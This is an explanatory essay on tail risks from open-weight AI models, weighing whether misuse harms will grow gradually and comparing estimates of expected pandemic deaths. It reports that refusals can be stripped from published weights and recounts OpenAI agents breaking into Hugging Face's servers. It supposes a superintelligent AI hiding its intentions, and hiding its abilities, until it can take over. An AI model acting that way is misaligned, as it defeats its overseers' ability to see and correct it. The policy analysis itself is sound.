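# Tail risks from open-weight AI models and how gradually they may arrive

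## What open-weight models are, and what makes a risk a tail risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting file can be as large as several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026), and a fast home connection can download it in an hour or two.

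Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Chinese companies led the field in open weights, with Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their leading models closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are roughly four months behind the best closed ones. Open models may therefore soon be able to do whatever the most capable closed models can do today, including dangerous things, and strangers could run them on their own machines with nobody watching. Researchers disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be and about whether smaller disasters would come first and give governments time to act.

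### A service and a file

Most people who use AI use a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control every dealing you have with the helper, while others let you take it home.

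Developers can give people access to a model without publishing its weights. Some offer it only inside their own app, some let outside programmers build on it, and some let customers retrain it on the developer's machines. In all of these cases the developer can still see how the model is being used and stop that use, but it loses both abilities once it publishes the weights.

Open source in the strict sense requires the training code and an account of the training data as well as the weights, though the press and companies often confuse it with "open-weight". Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about data that the standard definition requires. That information matters to scientists who want to reproduce a model, but its absence hardly limits misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it. Licence terms also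 do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

The benefits of openness come from the same loss of control. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, a hospital can keep patient records on site, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. When OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

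### What survives release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of which safeguards still work after a model's weights are published. The table summarizes the part on misuse.

| Safeguard | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | The model never learns it | Still works, with gaps |
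| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Come with the file, but users can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer sees misuse and cuts people off | Lost on private machines |
| Fixes and withdrawal | The developer changes or retires the model for everyone | Existing copies stay as they are |

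Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues think that training designed to make refusals stick can at best make removing them more of a nuisance. Would-be criminals don't each need the skill to do this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one competent team can strip a model of its refusals and republish it for everyone else.

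Data filtering is harder to undo, because nobody can switch back on an ability that the model never had. But a model that knows nothing about a subject can still use a textbook that someone gives it, and some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Finding a vulnerability in a program, for example, takes the same skill whether you mean to fix it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can help against hacking at all as an open question. The method therefore looks more promising against biological attacks than against cyberattacks.

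Developers report little of this work. Among the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 that Casper and colleagues examined, only six had documents that mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, sometimes in a single sentence. Only OpenAI reported testing what a malicious user could get its gpt-oss models to do by retraining them. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

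A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot reverse an open release, which makes open release unlike most other business decisions (see the last row of the table). In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but a determined user will find the file elsewhere.

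A developer can control an open-weight model only before it publishes the weights. Z.AI, a Chinese open-weight developer that wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. The company then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

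None of this makes closed models safe. People often get round their safeguards, and their weights can leak. Meta's first Llama model was on the open internet a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. But the developer of a closed model can look for misuse and respond to it. When Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to tighten its safeguards. Anthropic could not have seen this misuse if the same people had been running an open model on their own computers.

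### Four steps from ability to harm

Arguments about how fast the danger is coming tend to conflate four separate events: a model acquires a dangerous ability, the ability becomes available to people who might abuse it, somebody uses it, and harm follows. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain but divides the last step into an initial harm and its wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, and the initial harm occurs when one of them gets him into an arms manufacturer's files. The impact comes later, when he sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die.

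Each step has its own delay, and the delays have little to do with one another.

Abilities can appear more abruptly than the underlying progress. In a hypothetical task with twenty stages that must all go right, a model that succeeds at each stage 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 12 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds at each stage 99 per cent of the time completes it about 82 per cent of the time. The developer of a closed model can widen access gradually, but publishing weights makes a model available to everyone at once, including hobbyists and foreign intelligence services. Whether the model is then misused depends on whether anyone with bad intentions notices it, has the hardware to run it (the largest models need a lot) and bothers to try. The time from misuse to harm also varies. A computer break-in may take an afternoon, but a biological attack needs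 a laboratory, materials and a pathogen that actually spreads, and the police or a vaccine may stop it first.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put great weight on these delays. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that the many steps in between give society many opportunities to intervene. Open release removes only the opportunities that the developer controls.

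"Gradual" can mean that models improve bit by bit, that access to them widens bit by bit, that criminals are slow to take up new tools, or that the damage from each attack climbs in small steps. Only the last gives the warning that a wait-and-see policy relies on, because a public that has seen ten people hurt has time to react before a thousand are. The other three can happen without it. For example, test scores could rise smoothly for years while nobody attempted an attack, and the first attempt could then cause great harm.

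### Averages that depend on rare events

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act, or the damage that results. Marginal risk is what a particular release adds to the danger, given the models, tools and information people already have. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In a simple case, the expected loss per year is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt does.

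A hypothetical example shows how uplift, marginal risk and expected loss differ. Suppose five people a year attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The expected loss is 500 deaths a year. If a developer then releases a model that raises each person's chance to one in 1,000, the uplift is tenfold, the expected loss rises to 5,000 deaths a year, and the marginal risk of the release is 4,500 deaths a year. But if an equally helpful model was already online, the new one still gives its users a tenfold uplift over working unaided, while its marginal risk is zero. And if five more people attempt an attack because they heard about the model, the expected loss doubles to 10,000 deaths a year, even though the model is no more capable.

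Marginal risk can also be negative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a release would increase or decrease a given risk, and a model that helps defenders more than attackers would decrease it. One weakness of the measure, as the 2026 edition points out, is that small increases accumulate. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent may all look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63 per cent.

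A tail risk is the risk of an outcome that is very unlikely in any one year but extremely harmful if it happens. For example, over a thousand years, some kind of attack might kill 10 people in each of 999 years and 30 million, roughly the toll of COVID-19, in the remaining year. The median, or typical, year has 10 deaths. The mean is about 30,010 deaths a year, and the one bad year accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of it. Someone who keeps records for only twenty of those years has a 98 per cent chance of missing the bad year, and would then report an average of 10, which is too low by a factor of three thousand.

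Harms of this sort are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rare largest events account for most of the total. Whether a harm is heavy-tailed depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. If attacks that kill ten times as many people are only five times as rare, each step up the scale adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step below, and the largest physically possible events account for most of it. If they are twenty times as rare, each step adds half as much, and ordinary events account for most of the expected loss. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups is zero, which is good evidence about the typical bioterrorist but very weak evidence about the mean death toll.

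However, neither the median nor the mean depends on the order of the years. The bad year could come first, without warning, or last, after 999 years of small attacks from which nobody learned anything because everyone had come to expect ten deaths. The worst case matters most when a distribution has a heavy tail, but judging whether a smaller, alarming event will happen first requires separate evidence.

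### Three harms and four views

Three harms dominate the debate. Hacking is already common, and open models could make it cheaper and more effective. Biological attack is rare, but the damage from a pathogen that spreads from person to person has almost no natural limit. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human interests in ways that people cannot stop, up to a takeover. Whether open weights increase the risk is most disputed for loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A LessWrong essay, *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate the …*, in effect replies that nearly all the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fail for open models because they depend on bad actors not having the weights.

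On what to expect and what to do, there are four main views.

- Alexander expects harm from human misuse to grow in steps until a first small disaster, a "foreshock", frightens governments into a ban, so he would not spend political effort on a ban now.
- The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic, though he thinks their benefits to safety research probably outweigh even that.
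- Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the alarm misguided in April 2026, and an open letter that July, which had 235 signatory companies by the count of Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, argued that relying on closed models alone is not inherently safe.
- Others take the spread of these abilities as given and want to use the time before it to prepare, among them Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, who agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that organisations must get ready, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls the wide spread of open models inevitable and resilience to their risks critical.

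## The view that harm will grow in steps and be stopped after a first small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries that AI could end in catastrophe, but in August 2026 he explained why he was neutral on banning open weights. He was prompted by a July 2026 open letter defending open models. Microsoft organised the letter, and Willison lists Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and, later, OpenAI among the signatories. Alexander had trouble finding anyone who admitted to opposing open models. Parts of the Trump administration disliked Chinese open models. Anthropic had said that it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but this was ambiguous because the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Most AI safety organisations had kept quiet.

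Alexander expects open models to do harm and governments to ban them eventually. He thinks the harm itself will convince governments, so people like him needn't spend their effort doing so.

1. Governments and the public resist paying to prepare for a danger that has not yet arrived, and react strongly, even excessively, once it has done harm.
2. AI will make attacks more effective by degrees, so it will double an attack's effectiveness before it multiplies it a thousandfold.
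3. Somebody will therefore carry out a small AI-assisted attack while very large ones are still out of reach.
4. That attack will frighten governments into restricting or banning open weights.
5. Campaigning for restrictions in advance is expensive and thankless, so people should keep it for dangers that would give no such warning.

Alexander supports the first premise by citing the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. All three provoked a reaction, but that is partly why they come to mind, and he doesn't look for harms that governments ignored.

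The fourth premise also assumes, though he doesn't say so, that a ban will come while the models in circulation can still cause only small disasters. Nobody can recall published weights, so a ban can only prevent the release of a more dangerous generation.

### Hacking and anthrax

Hacking suits the argument well because it is so common. Alexander observes that hundreds of people are hacked every day, so some criminal would soon try a new model. He expects billions of dollars in damage and lawsuits against companies with poor security, followed by a panic and a ban. He also allows that defenders with AI might hold the attackers off, which would make a ban unnecessary. He finds it implausible that hacking would destroy the internet while the government did nothing.

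Alexander does not estimate how much harm it would take for a government to act, so his prediction fits a ban after 5 billion dollars of damage as well as one after 500 billion. Anyone deciding whether to wait would want that estimate.

Bioterrorism worries him more. He takes comfort from the poor record of past bioterrorists, but adds that Wikipedia's list of attacks leaves out people caught before they released anything, as in the case of a Las Vegas biolab. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, also scale badly, because the people exposed to them don't spread them through a city.

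Suppose someone mails anthrax and would have killed one person without a model's help. If a model doubles the attack's effectiveness, two people die. Alexander thinks those two deaths would be enough to make the government panic and "ban everything". He can't imagine attackers wiping out whole towns every week while officials do nothing.

The example works only if investigators find out that AI was involved. Two deaths from anthrax look much the same whether the killer consulted a model or a textbook. If he ran an open model on his own computer, no developer has a record of the conversation, though the police might find one on his hard drive. The example also relies on a weapon whose death toll can rise in small steps, such as from one to two. Attacks with an engineered virus that spreads from person to person might fail completely until one kills millions.

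### The objection he takes most seriously

Alexander himself says the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first attack anyone saw would then be the large one, so the third premise would be false even though the second was true.

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Even one attempt a year would probably give some warning if AI took ten years to go through those doublings, but might well give none if it took ten months.

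He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, so more people will attempt them during the interval. If that turns out to be wrong, he thinks hacking alone will be enough to get people's attention.

Alexander offers no evidence for the first reply, though it is plausible that a tool that makes a crime easier would lead more people to attempt it. More attempts are also an uncomfortable thing to hope for, because each one could bring either a warning or a catastrophe. If the first attempts come late, when the models are already very good, the catastrophe may come before any warning.

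The second reply is better supported, because AI-assisted hacking is already happening. But it holds only if a government alarmed by hacking would restrict the models themselves. The government could instead make companies fix their software, or hold them liable for breaches. Such measures might deal with the hacking and leave the next open model just as useful to a bioterrorist. Alexander concedes that the risk is real but thinks the gradual course is more likely.

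### Why takeover is different

A takeover by a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, fails Alexander's test for waiting. An AI that wanted to take power would have every reason to hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small attack beforehand for anyone to react to. Alexander compares it to Japan before the attack on Pearl Harbor, except that a superintelligence would be clever enough not to miscalculate. Researchers may also need years to learn how to align such a system, that is, to make it reliably act as people intend. Alexander therefore thinks it right to spend political effort on preventing takeover in advance.

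Alexander doesn't think he should campaign against open models, even though anyone can retrain them to ignore their alignment, because closed models will reach each level of ability first. Nobody currently knows how to align AI, so there is no safe situation for hobbyists to ruin. If the large companies never learn, their own models will be the first to threaten a takeover, and a ban on open weights wouldn't prevent that. If they do learn, the world will have aligned closed models for about six months before open models of the same ability arrive. The aligned models could use that time to warn people, prepare defences and work out a strategy, and Alexander expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

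He once objected to openness on these grounds. When OpenAI planned in 2016 to share its work, he and others assumed that advanced AI would consist of clever algorithms that anyone could copy and build on, so every recipient could become a leading laboratory. But training turned out to need enormous computing power. People who download a model today can use and adapt it, but he thinks they can't make it more capable than the leading models.

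This argument depends heavily on the six-month lead. Alexander says that the lead has lasted for several years and seems likely to continue, though Mozilla's more recent estimate is nearer four months. The value of six months also depends on what people do with it, since a power station's computers still need patching after an aligned model gives a warning. If models improve faster each year, a six-month lead will mean a larger gap in ability. That would give the defenders' AI a greater advantage when the open model arrived, but leave people less time to understand each new danger.

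### What his neutrality amounts to

Alexander takes the case for open weights seriously. Users can own an open model more fully than a subscription, because no company can change its rules or withdraw it. If AI becomes central to economic life, he thinks this could decide whether people enter that future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". There are other ways to stay free, but he considers them fewer and harder. Because he thinks little is lost by waiting, he would give supporters of open models a chance to show that they can manage the dangers, though he would be shocked if they succeeded.

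He also has a tactical reason. The coalition behind open weights is powerful and sincerely believes it is right. He thinks that if AI safety advocates fought it before any disaster, they would use up all their goodwill and still lose. He advises them to state the prediction honestly and take no action on it. They can still back a policy that is good for other reasons and happens to hurt open models, as long as they admit the damage and don't present it as a benefit. He knows that accepting billion-dollar hacks and anthrax deaths sounds callous, and the main text of his essay ends, "if this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well".

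Someone can agree with his forecast and still reject his advice. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also warns that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness altogether. It therefore argues for acting beforehand, with stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and standards for when a model is too dangerous to publish. People who value open models have especially strong reason to prevent an incident that could get those models banned.

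Events in the summer of 2026 also complicate the claim that nobody acts early. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, mentions reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The concerns it describes are mostly about rivalry with China: that Chinese companies were copying American models' abilities, and that their models might become more widely used than American ones. In August the forecasting group Sentinel reported that a Chinese open-source company had delayed publishing a model's weights because of cyber risks, the first such delay. So a government could ban models for reasons of trade and national rivalry before any disaster, and some developers will hold back without waiting for one. Neither case shows that a government will sacrifice much to prevent a catastrophe it has not yet seen, and Alexander's argument relies most on that part of the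 first premise.

### Releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt

The hope that people will learn to handle AI by encountering it gradually predates Alexander's essay. OpenAI made it company policy under the name "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, argued for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from each. That way, nobody would have only one chance to get a dangerous system right, and policymakers would have time to regulate while the stakes were low. The company listed open-sourcing among the ways of getting AI into wider use. It also said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because its releases were empowering malicious people.

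In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten soon afterwards, Alexander objected that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted to it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

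Alexander guessed at some unstated reasons for this haste, and one of them, which he called the "Fire Alarm Argument", closely resembles his own later view. The argument is that at some point an AI will do something frightening, perhaps killing a few people with a drone, and the world will finally respond. Moving fast now might lengthen the time between that event and something far worse. Alexander doubted this. He wrote that many things would have to go right, including the government responding responsibly to an AI crisis instead of ignoring it or making it worse.

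The two essays can be reconciled because they address different decisions. In 2023 Alexander asked whether the prospect of an alarm justified speeding AI up, and in 2026 he asked only whether to spend effort on a ban. But his earlier doubt about governments applies to both. His account of the Fire Alarm Argument also included the possibility that five months would be too short for a useful response. In 2026 he was relying on a six-month lead, though he now imagined aligned AI helping to use the time.

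OpenAI has given more than one account of how it arrived at its policy of iterative deployment. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and at first released only a smaller one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company believed at the time that AI would jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it needed to practice by treating weak systems with great caution. The document says OpenAI later came to see progress as continuous, which meant that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says the worry about GPT-2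 was misplaced in retrospect but led OpenAI to the strategy.

GPT-2 is a useful precedent because the worry was about publishing its weights. A developer can make even an open release somewhat gradual by publishing a weaker model first and watching what people do with it. But the developer learns less than it would from a closed model, because it has to rely on reports from users, researchers, victims and the police.

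OpenAI has since attached more conditions to the policy. Its 2025 statement says that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that the company might offer them only to trusted users, or release their outputs but not the models themselves. It also says that, before sharing weights, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify them. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that open models about as capable as those available at the time should face minimal new regulation. It added that superintelligence might spread too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, in which case ordinary regulation would probably not help much.

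Altman's 2026 statement widens the policy into what he calls resilience. Society would have to build its own defences, such as medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and use AI to secure important software. By September the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had gone further. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each limit. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had suspended training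 and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security.

OpenAI, the best-known advocate of learning by release, no longer relies on release alone. For the most capable systems, it now wants proof of safety before the next step. This is compatible with Alexander's position, because OpenAI's main concern is losing control of AI, the one danger for which he also rejects waiting. Altman and Alexander still disagree about misuse. Altman wants society to build defences as each new ability arrives, while Alexander expects it to do little until somebody gets hurt.

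### Whether open release brings danger to light sooner

A stronger claim for open models, made on an AI safety forum in 2026, is that releasing them continuously makes an existential catastrophe less likely. The reasoning is that criminals will try whatever they can download, so if an open model can do serious damage, one of them will soon find out. The damage is limited to what that model can do, and the public sees it and governments respond before the next, slightly better model appears.

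A company's secret models get no such test. They may seem harmless only because nobody has given them a sufficiently malicious instruction, and their abilities can grow a lot before outsiders learn of them. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this account, since the agents belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed. On this view, a visible run of small disasters is better than a long quiet period followed by a large one. Like Alexander, the argument's proponent expects that the US government will have to stop open releases at some point and will do so in time.

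The reasoning is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Thousands of people try to break into computers, so if a new model leads to no serious break-ins for several months, that is some evidence of its limits. Hardly anyone attempts a biological attack, so a few months without one are almost no evidence. The argument also assumes that if criminals giving a model the worst possible instructions can't cause a disaster, a misaligned model probably can't cause one by itself. This holds only if the model does its best for the criminals. A model that was hiding its abilities, as in Alexander's takeover case, could hide them from criminals too. The argument also covers only the open model that people have tried, and the strongest closed models are months ahead of it.

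The forum argument also differs from Alexander's on the lag between closed and open models, which he counts as protection. In the forum argument the lag is a drawback, because open models that trail too far behind reveal a danger only after closed models have advanced well past it. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when the lag was longer, agrees with Alexander and gives a year or two as the ideal, so that the world can assess the risks and prepare.

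The choice would be easier if people could get the warning without anyone committing a crime. The forum argument's proponent, who does not want anyone to cause a disaster for the sake of the lesson, suggests that responsible testers find out how many data centres current open models could break into. They could then use the results to get the owners to fix the weaknesses before better models arrive. Testers could do the same with closed models before anyone publishes an open equivalent. However, Alexander's first premise implies that governments would not respond to a test as they would to a disaster.

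## The view that rare pandemics already make the expected loss large

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the harm from open models in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. Almost all the harm he counted comes from pandemics that will probably never happen, so unlike Alexander's argument, his estimate doesn't depend on a small disaster coming before a large one. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, and had said it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. Greenblatt thought other companies had similar models or soon would, and asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of one.

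He estimates about 100,000 more expected deaths a year in that world than in one where only closed models have the ability and their developers guard them well against misuse. The estimate is for all open models at that level combined, not for each release.

The comparison also assumes better safeguards than closed models had at the time. Greenblatt noted that OpenAI's o3 and two rival models were on sale without such safeguards, and he estimated the chance that o3 could already give amateurs substantial help at perhaps 35 per cent. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly guarded closed model, an open model adds less risk.

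### Where the 100,000 comes from

Greenblatt puts COVID-19's death toll at around 30 million and thinks open models would add "somewhat more than 0.1%" to the yearly chance of a similar pandemic. At 0.1 per cent, that is 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total of 100,000. Reaching that total would require either an added chance of about 0.33 per cent, or one in 300, with the same death toll, or an average death toll of 100 million with the added chance still at 0.1 per cent.

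| Added chance of a pandemic each year | If it kills 2.5 million | If it kills 30 million | If it kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 deaths a year | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 300 | 8,300 | 100,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 25,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

Copycat attacks could also make up the difference. Greenblatt worries that heavy press coverage of a few early incidents might lead disturbed people to imitate AI-assisted bioterrorism, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. If there is a one in four chance of this, and it would multiply attempts by ten, the added chance of a pandemic rises from 0.1 per cent to an average of 0.325 per cent, and the expected toll rises to 97,500 deaths a year.

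This worry complicates Alexander's argument. He expects a small, frightening attack to bring a ban, but Greenblatt fears the same attack would inspire more attackers, and both could happen. If governments then took a year to act, the attack might raise the risk of a catastrophe before a ban lowered it.

The added chance is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each one starts a pandemic. A one in 300 chance per year could come from one attempt a year with a one in 300 chance, or one attempt a decade with a one in 30 chance. Greenblatt says his estimate depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent.

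A commenter thought there were hardly any attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and many of the entries needed no biological weapon, yet terrorists don't seem to carry out such plans. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers reduces the risk substantially. But he doubted that anyone could confidently rule out a handful of slightly competent attempts, which is all that probabilities as low as his require. Another commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

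Waiting will not show whether Greenblatt's estimate is right. Even if the added chance is exactly one in 300 a year, there is a 97 per cent chance that ten years will pass without such a pandemic.

### Two comparisons

One reader compared the estimate with the historical record. He calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At today's population, that would be about 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would increase the toll by about 4 per cent. He said he had little idea whether this was too low or too high.

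The comparison shows that Greenblatt's prediction is not out of scale with natural pandemics. It can't show whether he is right, because we can learn almost nothing from natural outbreaks about how many people will try to start one. The average also rests on very few events. If the 1918 influenza killed about 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive, a common estimate, it accounts for more than three quarters of the deaths in that average. The 4 per cent figure sounds small only because the baseline is so large, and a new cause of 100,000 deaths a year would normally be a major public health problem.

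Greenblatt knew of more formal models based on expert surveys but thought they were not yet public. Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, has since published one in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers only "lone wolves", individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti imagines AI that enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan the attack. He estimates that without new countermeasures, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work estimated a smaller rise in expected deaths, from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

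Righetti and Greenblatt disagree about the inputs more than their totals suggest. Righetti's increase in probability, 0.85 percentage points, is more than twice what Greenblatt needs, but his epidemic kills 2.5 million people, a twelfth of Greenblatt's figure. Combining Righetti's probability with Greenblatt's death toll gives 255,000 deaths a year, while combining Greenblatt's 0.1 per cent with Righetti's death toll gives 2,500. So how deadly an amateur's virus would be matters at least as much as how many amateurs try, but it gets much less attention in the argument over Greenblatt's post.

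Righetti's 14,000 is also a median. His 90 per cent range is heavily skewed, from 1,200 to 305,000, so the mean is well above the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal, which roughly means that the true figure is as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it, the mean increase is about 50,000 deaths a year. That is half of Greenblatt's estimate, but it covers a narrower class of attackers.

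Both calculations multiply judgements rather than measured quantities. The predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* also rest on judgement, with experts expecting a substantially higher risk of a large human-caused epidemic if models passed certain tests. But getting the expected loss down to a few hundred deaths a year takes fairly extreme assumptions, either that almost nobody will try to make a virus this way or that such a virus would soon stop spreading.

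### Why he would still not oppose the releases

Greenblatt values each death at 1 million to 10 million dollars, including the wider economic damage from pandemics. At that value, 100,000 deaths cost 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 per cent more than offering the same model as a closed service would. He doubts that it would. Open release at this level therefore does more harm than good, counting only its ordinary benefits and this one harm.

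He still thinks the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the harms, because he is much more worried about AI takeover. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model however they like, study it without its refusals and examine its inner workings. They also make more people aware of what AI can do, which might lead governments to take the danger seriously.

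Such an uncertain benefit can outweigh the deaths because the expected toll from takeover is so large. Twenty per cent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open release needs to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to make up for 100,000 deaths. But if open release increased the danger of takeover by one part in 16,000, it would add another 100,000 expected deaths. This could happen, for example, because open models help outside researchers make AI more capable, as Greenblatt acknowledges. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open release slightly raises or slightly lowers the danger of takeover, which nobody has measured.

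A commenter on the post questioned whether the benefit existed. He looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, R1 and V3, and found little. Researchers were mostly using much smaller models. These become dangerous later, and their developers can remove biological material from the training data without losing many customers. A company could publish small models for researchers and keep its largest one closed. Greenblatt replied that some people used fairly large models and that he expected the benefits of large ones to grow as the tools improved. He also thought there was a substantial chance that further open models would make no real difference. That concession weakens his case considerably, because the deaths remain just as likely even if the research turns out to be useless.

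His support would also weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, because open weights would then add much less. If he expected governments and companies to handle future risks competently, he would no longer think the deaths worth accepting.

Greenblatt's practical advice resembles Alexander's, although Alexander gives it because he expects harm to provoke a ban. Greenblatt calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" and will not campaign for it. He also thinks people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against it, since open models are popular and the fight would take a lot of resources. He would still call it an aggressive act for a company to make such a decision alone, without an impartial and legitimate body such as a citizens' assembly. He encourages people to criticise companies that break their own safety policies,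 test their models badly or mislead the public.

He is much less hesitant about precautions. He thinks developers should at least remove virology from the training data, which he guesses would cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a determined attacker could put the material back. He also thinks companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk at this level of ability by checking sequences and customers better. If removing virology from the training data alone saved an expected 50,000 lives a year, it would be worth at least $50 billion a year by his figures.

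### The point at which he changes his mind

Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can either speed up AI research significantly, making algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or carry out autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with the latter ability could copy itself to new machines, get the resources it needs and keep running without human help. He also thinks the biological risk will be much higher once models can speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he is less sure that this alone would make open release harmful on balance.

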